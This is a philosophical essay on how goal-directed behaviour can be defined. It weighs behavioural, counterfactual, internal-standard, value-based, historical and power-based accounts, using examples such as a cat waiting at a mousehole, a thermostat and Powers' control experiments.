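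The cream is easy to rule out as the cat's goal, because crouching at a hole does nothing to obtain it. A cat on the sofa would reach the cream just as surely but would miss most of the mice. Braithwaite could therefore exclude the cream by adding that the behavior must improve the chances of the outcome, which is close to Sommerhoff's condition that other responses would fail. This would not exclude stronger rivals to the mouse, such as catching a vole, getting something to eat or having something to chase, since crouching at the hole makes all of these more likely. If the cat leaves with nothing, its behavior gives little indication of which outcome it was after.

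Developmental psychologists meet a similar ambiguity in the A-not-B error. A baby of about nine months finds a toy under cover A several times. She then watches an adult hide it under cover B, but reaches for A again. This is an error if she is trying to get the toy, but a success if she is trying to repeat a familiar reach.

Barandiaran and Rama analyze this experiment in detail in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. On their account, goal-directed behavior can end in success, in continued effort that is sensitive to the goal, or in "coherent abandonment". What the baby does when she finds nothing is therefore useful evidence of her goal. She probably wanted the toy if she goes on to look under B, and probably didn't if she is content with the empty cover. But Braithwaite needs a way to identify the goal without using the concept of a goal, and their account cannot provide one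 because it describes how behavior begins, adjusts and ends *in relation to a goal*.

### Not knowing the goal and there being none to know

The multiple goals problem can look like ordinary ignorance. Tugby imagines that his baby son has sometimes cried at night without waking his parents. Perhaps the boy wanted milk, play or a cuddle. His parents cannot now find out which, just as the police may never find out who stole a purse, even though there is a fact about who stole it.

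Taylor can treat the crying this way because, on his account, a desire settles what the purpose is, whether or not anyone discovers it. Someone who thinks that having a goal *consists* in a pattern of behavior cannot make the same comparison. On that view, if the pattern fits milk, play and cuddling equally well, there is no further fact for the parents to discover. Tugby therefore argues that the problem is metaphysical (about what the facts are) as well as epistemic (about what anyone can know of them). He thinks there should be a definite fact about the goal in such cases.

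It is not so clear what a young baby is crying for. He may be uncomfortable in a way that either milk or company would relieve, and it may be a mistake to insist that he was crying for one rather than the other. A defender of the behavioral theories could accept the same conclusion about the cat, which may be waiting only for something edible that moves.

Suppose two adults search the same empty drawer with the same movements, one for a key and the other for a stamp. They have different goals, and each knows what his own is. A theory of purpose that cannot distinguish their goals is incomplete. Its defenders have to appeal to more than the movements that occurred, either to what each person would have done on finding a key or to something inside him, such as a standard for when to stop.

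### A condition instead of an object

Rosenblueth and colleagues have a simpler reply to the argument about signals. They defined a goal as a final condition, and a condition does not have to send signals, as the thermostat example showed. Tugby reports that both Nissen and Justin Garson thought negative feedback arguably involves input from the target by definition, but that description fits a homing torpedo much better than a thermostat.

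The argument also uses "goal" in two senses, as the 1943 paper does. If the goal is the object pursued, a visible mouse sends signals and coronium does not. If the goal is the state to be reached, it sends no signals during any pursuit, so the objection would count against every pursuit, including the torpedo's. The 1943 paper should have referred to signals about the present state rather than signals from the goal. With this correction, the argument's first premise is false.

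Searches still fit the corrected definition badly. The error in a room's temperature has a size and a direction, and both can guide the correction. A chemist searching for coronium has no measurable distance to close. His error is "not found" in the tenth year just as it was on the first day, so it may keep him searching but can't guide the search. The same is often true of a man looking for keys that do exist. He could count the unopened drawers and reduce that number to zero, but that would achieve the goal of opening every drawer, whether or not he found the keys.

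The correction also leaves open what determines the final condition when a system never reaches it. Suppose that on a very cold day a heater at full power can warm a room to only 16 degrees. Whether the thermostat is set to 18, 20 or 25, the heater runs all day and the room stays at 16. If the heater were strong enough to reach the setting, it would switch off at a different temperature in each case. The multiple goals problem therefore arises even for a thermostat, where it can't be blamed on the difficulty of knowing an animal's mind. An observer could find the setting by reading the dial or waiting for a milder day, but both require evidence beyond the behavior on the cold day.

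### The machine that always overshoots

Tugby suggests that a machine like the light-chasing one in the 1943 paper might consistently overshoot and never recover. The light exists and its signals reach the machine, so the goal-object is not missing. But if the machine always overshoots, no causal chain ends in a hit, so hitting the light is not its goal under Braithwaite's definition.

Rosenblueth and colleagues say that the machine's goal is to hit the light. If they base this on its being "designed with the purpose of impinging upon a moving luminous goal", they are relying on the designer's purpose, which Taylor accused them of borrowing. Identifying the goal with the machine's usual result would be worse, because from many starting positions the machine swings ever more widely, and its goal would then be to miss. Ehring gave a similar example, which Tugby discusses, of a bird of prey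 whose goal is to kill but which systematically misses and generally only wounds its prey.

The machine's corrections are better evidence of its goal than its results are. In the overheated room described earlier, the controller adds 20 degrees when the room is at 12 and removes 30 when it is at 32. An observer who assumes that each correction is proportional to the room's distance from some fixed temperature can work out that temperature, even though no reading ever equals it and each is farther from it than the last. A rise of 20 degrees in the room changes the correction by 50, or 2.5 per degree, so the initial correction of 20 would fall to zero if the room were 8 degrees warmer, at 20 degrees.

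An observer can thus infer a goal from behavior even if the system never reaches it. But this method works only if the corrections vary with the error. The heater at full power produces the same output all day, and the cat at the empty hole makes no corrections from which an observer could infer that its goal is a mouse. The method would also identify the bottom of a bowl as the goal of a ball rolling in it, so it does not answer the overbreadth objection.

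The answer is incomplete even for the light-chasing machine. It would stop correcting its steering whenever it pointed straight at the light, which fits either the goal of hitting the light or the goal of facing it, with any collision a side effect. If the machine sometimes got to the light, an observer could see whether it stopped just before hitting it. Because it never gets there, the observer cannot tell from its corrections which goal it has.

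Rosenblueth and colleagues write that badly damped feedback becomes "positive instead of negative for certain frequencies of oscillation". Their definition of teleological behavior requires negative feedback, so taken strictly, this would exclude the machine just when it begins to fail and make success part of their definition too. They can hardly have meant this, because they write that when the cerebellar patient spills his water, "the purpose will not be fulfilled", which implies that he had one. There is little doubt what his purpose was, because someone gave him the task and he can say that he is trying to do it.

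## Fixing the goal by what would happen or by an internal standard

Unlike the patient, a cat at an empty hole or a heater running at full power on a very cold day cannot report its goal. Defenders of the behavioral theories have therefore looked for another fact that determines the goal of such systems. Some appeal to what the system would do in other circumstances, and others to a standard inside the system, such as a thermostat's setting. Neither group wants to rely on a designer's wishes or an unexplained desire, since that would concede Taylor's point.

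### If a mouse had come out

Scheffler's suggestion for rescuing Braithwaite's account already relied on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in circumstances that did not occur. In Tugby's exact version, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to come out of the hole, the cat would catch it by persistent means, such as chasing it if it ran. This statement does not refer to a goal, and it can be true even if the hole never held a mouse. Similarly, the dog pawing at the door of the cave is trying to get out if it would leave however the door opened.

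Defining the goal by what would happen was a small step for the theory, because Sommerhoff had already defined directive correlation by what would happen if circumstances varied, and Nagel had described how the kidneys would have responded to more or less water. The definition also works for some searches for things that never existed. If volcanic gases had contained coronium, the chemists might well have found it. It does not work for Hobbes's attempt to square the circle, because his ruler and compasses could not have done it under any circumstances.

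The counterfactual is too strict even for ordinary cats, which miss many of the mice they chase. A stronger objection comes from cases in which a real goal disappears as soon as the situation that would test it arises. Suppose that whenever a mouse came out, the cat's owner would offer the cat some salmon, which it prefers. The cat would then forget the mouse and not catch it, although it had been waiting for one until that moment. Tugby finds an older case of the same kind in Nissen's 1981 criticism of Nagel, where a person has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock.

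Nissen also described someone who intends to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as he tried. Tugby groups him with the person at the lock, but the lifter loses his ability and may go on wishing he could lift the weight, while the person at the lock loses the goal itself. A definition based on what someone would achieve treats the two alike.

In other cases the system keeps its goal and its abilities, but something outside it gets in the way. If a sheet of glass covers the mousehole, the cat can be as keen and agile as ever and still catch nothing.

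Behavior can also look like the pursuit of a goal other than the actual one. Ehring's bird of prey would pursue any new victim around every obstacle and then only wound it, so by the counterfactual test its goal is to wound, not to kill.

This last case is less decisive than it looks, because the bird's behavior does not end with the wound. If it goes on attacking a wounded rabbit, and stops to eat when it comes across a dead one, killing fits the whole pattern better than wounding does. If it flew off after each wound and ignored dead rabbits, there would be little reason to think it wanted to kill. A defender can therefore answer Ehring with more counterfactuals, but he has to choose the additional circumstances, and he seems to do so by already knowing what birds of prey are after.

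### "Unless something prevents it"

Philosophers met all three kinds of counterexample again when they tried to define dispositions, which are tendencies such as fragility. The obvious definition is that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. On this kind of definition, a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it into any conductor that touched it. C. B. Martin objected in 1994 by imagining a device that cuts the power to a live wire at the instant of contact. The wire is live until something touches it, but the definition implies that it never was. Tugby points out that Nissen had published his example of the lock more than a decade before Martin's objection.

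The other two kinds have counterparts too. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent it by absorbing the radiation, without changing the uranium itself, much as the glass over the hole leaves the cat unchanged. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a noise when struck, and someone nearby who hates the noise and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile, just as Ehring's bird would wound its victims without having that as its goal.

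Lewis tried to exclude devices like Martin's by requiring the object to keep, throughout the process, the internal property responsible for its disposition. Tugby adapts this to the cat, which would catch a mouse if one came out *and* the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties. The salmon is no longer a problem, because it works by changing the cat, but the glass still is.

Tugby does not say which properties the cat must keep. If one of them is the cat's interest in catching a mouse, the definition uses the idea of a goal to explain what a goal is. A physiologist might name a brain state instead. But if that state keeps the cat at the hole, it may be a better candidate for what fixes the goal than anything the cat would do if a mouse appeared.

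In 1976 Woodfield, working out what Braithwaite could say, considered the broader condition that the behavior *would* have ended in the goal event if there had been no obstacles. Here the lack of an essential condition also counts as an obstacle, so the proposal covers the missing mouse as well as the sheet of glass.

Woodfield's condition then depends on what counts as an obstacle. Nobody could list every obstacle, since almost anything might stop a cat from catching a mouse. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the condition amounts to saying that the cat would catch a mouse unless something prevented it. Tugby objects that this is trivially true and so explains nothing.

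It also brings back the multiple goals problem. The lack of a mouse is an obstacle to catching a mouse, but the lack of cream is equally an obstacle to drinking cream. To count only the missing mouse as an obstacle, we must already know that the cat is after a mouse. Tugby makes a similar complaint about requiring "ideal" conditions for the trapped dog. Bitter cold that would make the dog turn back is not ideal for getting out, but it may be excellent for a dog that wants to stay in.

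Tugby mentions a more promising proposal from the dispositions debate, by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, that an object has a disposition if it would respond in the right way in a suitable proportion of cases. For the cat, this might mean that it would catch the mouse in 40 out of 100 varied situations in which one came out. A few situations with salmon or a sheet of glass in them would then make no difference. But a suitable proportion for a cat is far too low for someone unlocking his own front door, and far too high for someone who buys a lottery ticket in order to win. It is hard to see how to set the proportion without considering how difficult the goal is, which requires already knowing what the goal is.

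The comparison need not worry a defender of Nagel much. Philosophers have failed to agree on a definition of fragility, but that is no reason to doubt that glass breaks because of how its molecules hold together. Likewise, the lack of a flawless definition of goal-directedness doesn't show that it involves anything beyond physical organization. Tugby takes these failures as a reason to explore the idea that goals are irreducible powers, not as proof of it.

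A difference between the sugar cube and the cat is a more serious problem for the counterfactual repair. A sugar cube is both brittle and soluble, and nobody asks which of these it is really disposed toward while it sits in the bowl. The cat also has several tendencies at once, such as chasing mice, drinking cream and stalking birds, and a full set of counterfactuals would describe them correctly. But the cat at the hole is supposed to be after a mouse now, and the counterfactuals don't identify which tendency is producing the crouch.

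Tugby also asks what makes such counterfactuals true. The natural answer for the trapped dog is that it would leave because it wants to get out, in which case the goal explains the counterfactual and not the other way around. The natural answer for a thermostat, however, does not mention a goal. The heating would come on at 17 degrees because of how the parts connect and where somebody has set the dial. A defender can hope for a similar explanation of what the dog would do.

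### A standard inside the system

Several philosophers concluded that a thermostat's dial, or whatever corresponds to it in other systems, fixes the goal. Garson reports in *Function and Teleology* that Edward Manier in 1971 and Frederick Adams in 1979 argued that a feedback system is goal-directed because an internal representation of the goal state governs it, whether or not the system ever reaches that state. Tugby explains that on Adams's view the feedback does not depend on signals from the target itself. In a thermostat, the position of the dial may represent the target. Roger Faber defended a similar view in 1986.

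William T. Powers, a physicist and engineer who turned to psychology, had developed a fuller version of the idea. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he complained that a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* had misled a generation of life scientists. In the diagram, an arrow marked "input" enters the system from outside. It represents the reference signal, the value with which the system compares what it senses, but psychologists took it for a sensory stimulus. Engineers draw the reference signal as an input because people operate their machines by setting it. Powers argued that in an organism the reference signal comes from within, and he wrote that another name for it is "purpose".

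The chapter *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* explains the arrangement with a car's cruise control, in which a comparator subtracts the measured speed from the set speed to get the error. The device can hold the set speed even though it detects only the car's speed and not hills, headwinds or a trailer. A human driver can do the same job with his eyes and right foot, but a passenger cannot change his target speed by pressing a button. If the passenger asks him to slow down, he may even get annoyed and speed up.

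An internal standard exists during the behavior, so it doesn't matter whether anything ever matches it. On a day so cold that the heater runs constantly at any setting, the position of the thermostat's dial still distinguishes one setting from another. If the cat's brain contains a standard that only a caught mouse would meet, the mismatch can last all afternoon without any signal from a mouse. The chemists compared what they found with a description of coronium, and iron did not fit it. Hobbes could compare each of his drawings with a standard that no drawing can meet.

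An internal standard also answers most of the counterexamples to defining the goal by what would happen. The person at the door changed standards when he saw the lock. Glass over the mousehole does not change the cat's standard, and Ehring's bird can have a standard for dead prey no matter how often it misses.

Fever is good evidence that some living things really have adjustable standards. Suppose a patient's temperature is 38 degrees Celsius, about a degree above normal. Early in the fever, he feels cold, shivers and reaches for a blanket. When the fever breaks, he feels hot at the same temperature and sweats. The corrections go in opposite directions, so something other than his temperature must have changed. Physiologists call it the set point. A desert iguana cannot warm itself by shivering, but an infected one will move closer to a heat lamp.

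Not every plausible example has a separate part that holds the standard. In the Watt governor, the speed at which the engine settles depends on the weights, the arms and the linkage to the valve together. A theory that requires a distinct reference signal may therefore exclude the machine that Nagel thought was the clearest case. But if the shape of the whole mechanism can count as the standard, the shape of a bowl may also count as one for a ball that settles at the bottom.

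### What a thermostat's setting is about

Woodfield thought that talk of representation in simple devices such as thermostats was only a metaphor, but Adams needs the representation to be literal. He also can't say that the dial represents 20 degrees because people read it that way, since the goal would then come from those people rather than from the thermostat. The thermostat would work the same way with the numbers scraped off the dial.

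One difficulty for Adams is that representations can be wrong, as when a map shows a bridge that isn't there. Garson notes that philosophers often explain such errors in terms of functions, treating a misrepresentation as something like a sign that fails to perform its function. Anyone who also follows Nagel in explaining functions by goals will have a circular account, in which goals depend on representations, representations on functions, and functions on goals.

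Adams looked for a solution in the work of Fred Dretske, who started from information. In *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action*, Adams and Mele (1987) adopt Dretske's view of how internal states acquire their content, and use "information" in a technical sense that rules out false information. Roughly, a thermometer's reading carries information about the temperature because it depends reliably on the temperature. This requires neither a mind nor a purpose. A defender of Adams could then say that a thermostat's setting represents 20 degrees because it matches the sensor's state when the room is at 20.

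But the sensor's state depends on several things. A traditional thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts when heated, so the strip bends as it warms. At a certain bend, it opens a switch that turns the heating off. Turning the dial changes how far the strip must bend. The bend carries information about both the room's temperature and the strip's, so it is unclear why the setting should be about the room's temperature rather than the strip's, or simply about a certain amount of bend.

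If a lamp is placed next to the thermostat, the strip warms and bends, the heating stays off, and the room cools to 14 degrees. The thermostat is in error if its setting is about the room, but not if it is about the strip, which is bent exactly as far as the dial requires. Dretske's notion of information is not enough by itself to settle which description is right, because with the lamp there, the bend no longer carries any information about the room, true or false.

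Organisms have the same gap between what they respond to and what the response seems to be for. Blood has to clot after an injury, but *Mistakes in action* explains that a short sequence of amino acids, not the injury itself, activates the platelets that clotting requires. The sequence reliably marks injury, but the article argues that such markers make mistakes and mimicry possible. Yet responding to the sequence where there is no wound is a mistake only if clotting is *for* wounds, and a comparison inside the platelet could hardly establish that.

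There is less doubt about what the standard concerns in more complicated systems. Suppose a heating system has different kinds of sensors in different places and ignores any reading that differs from the rest. A lamp beside one sensor will not disrupt the heating. Across many such disturbances, the room stays near 20 degrees, while the state of each sensor may vary a good deal. It is then more reasonable to say that the standard concerns the room. A person who suspects his thermometer is wrong can likewise look at another one or open a window. The simple thermostat has no second way to check the temperature, and its setting is probably about the bend of the strip, if it is about anything.

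### Testing what a system controls

Powers would not have objected to this conclusion about the thermostat, because he held that control systems control what they sense. His method for identifying the variable a system controls is a quantitative version of the kind of test that Rosenblueth and Wiener had proposed. The investigator guesses which variable it is, calculates how far a certain push would move that variable if nothing opposed it, and then applies the push. If the variable moves much less than expected, and the system's own actions account for the difference, the guess has passed the main part of the test.

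Suppose a steady push would move a variable by 10 units and the system uses proportional control with a gain of 9, which means that it pushes back with 9 units for every unit of error that remains. Call the remaining error *x*. It equals the push minus the correction:

*x* = 10 − 9*x*

So 10*x* = 10, and *x* = 1. The variable moves by 1 unit and the system cancels the other 9. In general, the error is the push divided by one plus the gain. Powers estimated that practiced people in his experiments had a gain of at least 30, so a push of 10 would move the variable by about 0.3 at most. A variable that the system does not control would move by the full 10.

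The last part of the test is to stop the system from sensing the variable. If the system was controlling the variable, the resistance should disappear. This step rules out variables that stay steady for some other reason. It would presumably rule out a pendulum, which resists a push but has no sensor to block, though that depends on having a good account of what a sensor is.

In one of Powers's experiments, a person sat before a screen showing four short bars of light, and a computer moved each bar up and down at random. A single handle moved all four bars by the same amount, but bars 1 and 3 went one way and bars 2 and 4 the other. Powers asked the person to choose any bar and hold it still. The chosen bar stayed in place while the others wandered. When cardboard hid the chosen bar, the person lost control of it, but covering the other bars had no effect.

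The investigator can use this method without knowing which bar the person has chosen. If the handle's effect and the computer's disturbance were unrelated, their variances (measures of how widely each varies) would add. If each had a variance of 100, a bar's variance should be about 200. If one bar's variance is only 4, the handle must be canceling the disturbance to that bar.

An investigator relying on ordinary correlations would have dismissed the stimulus that caused the person's handle movements. In these experiments, the person was responding to the controlled bar, but he kept it so steady that it usually had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the movements. The disturbance, which he could not see, usually had a correlation of more than 0.99 with them.

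Powers also asked people to hold some other feature of the display constant, without telling them which. Many were baffled at first, but they learned to keep two bars level with each other, or three bars in a straight line. The test can also distinguish these goals. Suppose the computer pushes bar 1 up by 10 units and leaves bar 4 alone, and the person's control is nearly perfect. If he is holding bar 1 still, he will move the handle far enough to bring it back down by 10, which also raises bar 4 by 10. If he is keeping bars 1 and 4 level, he will move the handle half as far, and both bars will end up 5 units above where they started.

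The test also helps with the water tank, where it was unclear whether the mechanism was for keeping the water at a certain level or for closing the valve. If someone drills a small hole in the tank, the float sinks slightly and holds the valve partly open, so water comes in as fast as it leaks out. The level stays close to where it was, but the valve no longer closes. By Powers's test, the mechanism controls the level, and the valve's position is one of the things it varies to do so.

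*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* applies the test to a Mr. Smith, who is walking down the street. He is getting exercise, wearing out his shoes and approaching a shop that sells newspapers. If he turns down a lift, that is consistent with wanting exercise. If he hears that the shop has run out and heads for a vending machine in the other direction, he probably wants a newspaper. But one goal may serve another. He may want the newspaper for the stock prices, and the stock prices because he hopes to retire at sixty. An investigator could tell him the prices and see whether he goes home, but each further goal requires a new guess and a new test.

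The test can also go wrong in the same ways as the counterfactual repair. Mr. Smith might want exercise and still accept a lift because it has begun to rain. This problem is less serious for Powers than for Braithwaite. If a reference signal fixes the goal, Mr. Smith's resistance to a disturbance is only evidence of what the signal is, and that evidence can be misleading without the theory being false.

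The test cannot distinguish between some rival hypotheses, however. It cannot separate two variables that no disturbance can move independently, such as the share of water in the plasma and the share of everything else. Nor can it decide whether a thermostat that responds to a lamp's heat was trying to control the room's temperature and failed, or was controlling the strip's temperature all along. Similarly, when a cat pounces on a toy, an investigator can establish which features of the toy attract the cat, but not whether the cat has caught what it was after or has mistaken the toy for a mouse.

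The test also fails when a system has no corrections left to make. The heater already at full power in a room at 16 degrees cannot respond to more cold. If the weather changes enough to lower the room's temperature by 10 degrees, the temperature will fall by the full 10, just as it would without a thermostat. Powers measured a person's reference value by noting where the bar stayed when nothing disturbed it. This method would give 16 for a thermostat set to 20, so someone would have to read the dial. An investigator can show the cat at the empty hole a mouse, a vole or a toy and watch what happens, but that is the counterfactual method again, and nobody knows exactly where in the cat's brain to look for the equivalent of a dial.

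## Adding need, value or history to behavior

Some philosophers think a system needs more than an internal standard to have a goal. A thermostat has such a standard, the temperature set on its dial, but they think it has no goal. Even a complete map of the cat's brain, with the equivalent of a dial marked, would therefore not convince them that the cat has one. They disagree about what else is needed. Some think that a thing with goals must need something, others that its behavior must do some good, and others that it must have the right kind of past.

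### Something at stake

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1953 that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. A thermostat serves the purpose of people who want a warm room, but it doesn't follow that the thermostat wants or needs anything. A homing torpedo has a sensor, a motor and a connection between them. Jonas thought that an animal also cares whether it gets what it is after, and that joining a sensor to a motor does not produce this concern.

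Nahas discusses Jonas's example of a pilot steering a ship with the help of mechanical devices. Most people would say that the purpose belongs to the pilot, not to a single whole formed by pilot and ship. If an automatic device replaces the pilot, however, a cyberneticist has to assign the purpose to the whole arrangement of sensor, motor and connection. Jonas concludes that the purpose has gone, whereas Rosenblueth and Wiener had replaced a car's driver with machinery to argue that nothing important changes. Neither example proves much, since readers are likely to judge it by what they already believe.

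Jonas has a better argument, which is that steering a steady course is only a means. If the pilot is following orders, the purpose is the commander's, and the commander has further reasons. This series of reasons has to end in what Jonas calls "ultimate concerns", which he traces to metabolism. A rock continues to exist without doing anything, as does a thermostat with its power off, but an organism has to keep taking in matter and energy and rebuilding itself, or it dies. Its survival therefore depends on what it does, which gives it a reason to seek food and avoid harm.

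This explains a difference between the patient with cerebellar disease and the machine that overshoots a light. Their movements are similar, but when the water spills, something has gone wrong *for the patient*. Similarly, the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem thought that illness exists because people feel sick, not because doctors find that they differ from the average. He also thought that living things can adopt new norms when the old ones fail, as Nahas illustrates with a patient who learns other ways to cope with his tremor.

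Canguilhem's student Gilbert Simondon held that stability is a means for an organism, not its goal. Ashby's learning machine could change its responses to keep certain quantities within fixed limits. On Simondon's view, an organism also reorganizes itself and moves beyond the balance it had been keeping. This ability does distinguish an organism from a thermostat, but it is hard to see why no machine could ever have it.

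The main difficulty for Jonas is explaining how anyone could detect concern. According to Nahas, he thought that people recognize purpose in other organisms by inference from their own inner experience, and that a disembodied observer would not see metabolism as purposive. Jonas admitted that scientists would regard this as a kind of treason. It also leaves him with two criteria, metabolism and the observer's inference. A chemist can detect metabolism, so if metabolism is sufficient for having a goal, the observer's inner experience is irrelevant. If it is not sufficient, Jonas needs to explain why the inference from human experience extends to an amoeba but not to an autopilot.

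The criterion of need also fits some organisms badly. A dried tardigrade, a tiny animal, can spend years with no measurable metabolism and revive in water. Jonas could say that it has no goals while dry, but then, like the thermostat, it has survived being switched off. Pacific salmon raise a different problem. They stop eating, swim upstream past obstacles, spawn and die. Their behavior is plastic and persistent, but it does not keep them alive.

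### Behavior that does some good

The salmon's journey is good for its offspring, and on Bedau's account that may be enough to give the journey a goal. He thinks a ball in a bowl lacks a goal because its return to the bottom is of no value to anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor on a steam engine benefits the people using the engine.

To support this, he leaves the ball unchanged and adds something that benefits from it. He imagines a creature whose balance organ is a marble-like object in a hollow. The creature keeps its balance as long as the object stays at the bottom. He also imagines people who test how stable a surface is by setting a marble in a bowl on it. In both cases the marble obeys the same laws as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system and contributes to its goal.

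A follower of Nagel could object that the creature adds complexity as well as value. Bedau replies that a complicated solar system might contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal. That shows that complicated surroundings are not enough to create a goal, but Nagel never thought they were. The creature presumably corrects its posture when the marble moves, which makes it plastic and persistent with respect to staying upright. A solar system makes no comparable corrections when its parts move. The creature example therefore shows that a marble can get a role from a larger system, but not that value gives the larger system its goal.

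For Bedau, something is good for a plant only if it promotes interests that the plant itself has, whatever anyone else thinks of the plant. Water meets this condition even though the plant takes no interest in water. Adding water to a draining bath keeps the vortex above the drain going, but the water is not good for the vortex, because a vortex cannot be better or worse off.

He leaves it to a theory of value to explain why plants have interests and vortices do not, which invites the charge of circularity. The obvious explanation is that a plant has natural ends, such as growing and reproducing, which water helps it reach. But this makes what is good for a thing depend on its goals, which already depend on what is good for it.

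Bedau offers three replies to the charge of circularity. The first is that there are other theories of value. The second is that even a theory based on natural ends might avoid the circle, depending on its details. The third is that a real circle could still be informative, because people can understand purposes without realizing that value is involved. The third reply is right about many pairs of ideas. Buying and selling, for example, are each easiest to explain through the other, and it is still worth learning how they are related. But the reply does not help anyone classify a new case. Someone who is unsure whether a hurricane has a goal cannot find out by asking what is good for the hurricane if answering that requires already knowing its goals.

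Some behavior benefits nobody. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. Near a town they may crawl toward the streetlights instead, going around obstacles, and many die. Bedau concedes in a note that a goal-directed system need not actually be of value, because somebody may only have believed or intended that it would be. This covers a useless gadget and Hobbes's attempts to square the circle, but not the turtle's crawl, which nobody intended. A defender could say that crawling toward light is usually good for turtles, but then the value lies in other cases, most of them in the past.

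Value also doesn't determine which goal a system has. A room at 18 degrees might be healthier for the people in it, but a thermostat set to 20 will still keep it at 20. A cat waiting at an empty hole would benefit from either a mouse or a vole, so the benefit doesn't determine which one it is waiting for.

The man who has bet on a marble is also an awkward case for Bedau, who denied that the man's caring about the marble gives it a goal. If the marble returns to the bottom, the man wins money, so its behavior benefits him just as the marble in the measuring instrument benefits its users. This doesn't contradict Bedau's view, because he held that value is necessary for having a goal, not sufficient. But the two cases plainly differ, and the most likely reason is that people put the marble in the instrument because its movements are useful, while the other marble would have rolled to the bottom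 whether or not anyone had bet on it.

### Behaving because of a result

Larry Wright, who had criticized Braithwaite with the example of the lump of clay, built an account around that "because". As Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, states it, a state *B* occurs for the sake of a state *G* just in case:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

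Koons attributes the same account to Charles Taylor, who is not the Taylor who attacked the 1943 definition.

The second condition is close to what Perry had found missing from a thermostat. A rat that turns left because left turns have led to food meets it, and the rat will eventually stop turning left if the food moves. Perry's furnace seems to meet it only if the history of its installation is included. An engineer connected the furnace to the thermostat to keep the house warm, so the furnace starts because starting tends to warm the room. In both cases the cause comes before the effect, since the rat's earlier turns led to food and the engineer already knew what furnaces do.

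A ball in a bowl fails the second condition, because it would roll down the slope wherever the slope led. But some things that lack a purpose meet both conditions. In 1976, Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices chlorine escaping from a broken hose but breathes it in and collapses before he can repair the break. The break releases gas, and it remains because it releases gas, so under Wright's conditions its purpose is to release gas.

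Natural selection is an obvious way to narrow the "because", since broken hoses were never selected for releasing gas. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 for the goal-directedness of organisms. Okasha explains that he wanted to separate it from discredited ideas such as a plan behind evolution. Mayr adopted the word for his program view. A "closed" program is fixed in the genes, while an "open" one can be modified by learning. Because the program exists before the behavior starts, the salmon's goal can influence its journey without backward causation.

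Nahas argues that teleonomy has the same defects that Jonas and Canguilhem found in cybernetics. Nobody can identify a goal from a DNA sequence. If a mutation sent salmon to a river where their eggs could not survive, and the genetic program determines the goal, then that river would be the new goal and nothing would have malfunctioned. To call it a mistake, a biologist has to appeal to what natural selection favored the program for doing, but then the program no longer determines the goal by itself. Mayr had wanted a cause that operates inside the animal in the present, but for Nahas, being physically inside the animal is not enough to make a goal the animal's own.

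Many philosophers accepted definitions that depend on history. In *Functions* (1993), Godfrey-Smith describes much of the work since Wright's 1973 article as refinement of Wright's original idea. Most of this work concerns functions, meaning what traits are for, which are not quite the same as goals. As Okasha remarks, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is. For behavior, the two often coincide. Attracting mates, for example, is both the function and the goal of a bird's dance.

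On these accounts, a trait's function is whatever effect led natural selection to favor it. Cats that waited at holes caught prey and left more kittens, which inherited the tendency to wait. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the best-known version. Her *In Defense of Proper Functions* makes a thing's "proper function" depend on a causal history of reproduction that links it to earlier things, and the break in the hose has no such history.

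Defining purpose by history accounts well for failure. The purpose of the cat's waiting is to catch prey, even if this cat never catches any, because earlier cats caught prey by waiting. The turtle heading for a streetlight has gone the wrong way, since the crawl spread because it got turtles to the sea. Likewise, the water in the tank with the bent float arm *should* stop an inch higher, at the line, because the makers chose the design to stop it there.

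The multiple goals problem remains, in a milder form. Waiting at holes helped ancestral cats by getting them mice, getting them small animals and filling their stomachs, and all three effects belong to the same causal chain. Okasha says that picking out one effect in such a chain as *the* function is partly a matter of convention, and that the same is probably true of the goal.

### A cat without ancestors

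Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges the matter there into an atom-for-atom copy of an ordinary cat. Donald Davidson made this kind of case famous in 1987 with a replica of himself. The new cat crouches at a mousehole, would pounce left or right as needed, and walks off at dusk. It will die if it doesn't eat, and a mouse would do it good. But it has no ancestors in which waiting was selected because it helped catch mice, so on a strict selection account its crouch has no purpose.

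That is hard to accept, because a mouse has the same reason to run from either cat, and anyone predicting the new cat's behavior has to treat it as a hunter. The system-property theorists avoided this problem because they held that a device's origin doesn't affect whether it has a goal.

The swamp cat is imaginary, but a mutation in an ordinary laboratory can raise the same difficulty. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out that a new trait may help bacteria survive immediately, although on a selected-effects account it has no function until selection has acted over generations. Newly invented tools raise a similar problem. Millikan can answer some of these cases with "derived" proper functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. A new tool could get its function from its inventor, whose capacity to make plans has a history. Neither the new mutation nor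 any trait of the swamp cat has a comparable source of function.

A defender can accept the result and say that the theory explains why a trait is there. Ordinary cats crouch at holes partly because crouching fed their ancestors, and that explanation is false of the swamp cat. If the swamp cat happened to form with a stiff leg, it would also be odd to call the leg defective, since nothing in the cat's past determines how the leg ought to work. These points are good ones about functions but much weaker ones about goals. Once the swamp cat had caught a mouse and returned to the hole because waiting had worked, it would meet Wright's conditions through learning. It is hard to believe that the same crouch, produced by the same mechanism, had no goal before the cat learned this and was aimed at mice afterwards.

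### Goals as powers

Tugby puts the direction back into the present system but does not try to reduce it to anything else. He proposes that a goal may be a power, an irreducible property directed by its nature at a certain outcome. Salt, for example, is directed at dissolving even if it never touches water. A goal-directed system would have special powers that it could exercise from many starting points and despite obstacles. The cat would catch an emerging mouse because it has such a power. This counterfactual follows from the goal, so an owner offering salmon or a sheet of glass over the hole can make it false while the cat still has the goal. On this view, the swamp cat has the same goals as any other cat because it has the same powers.

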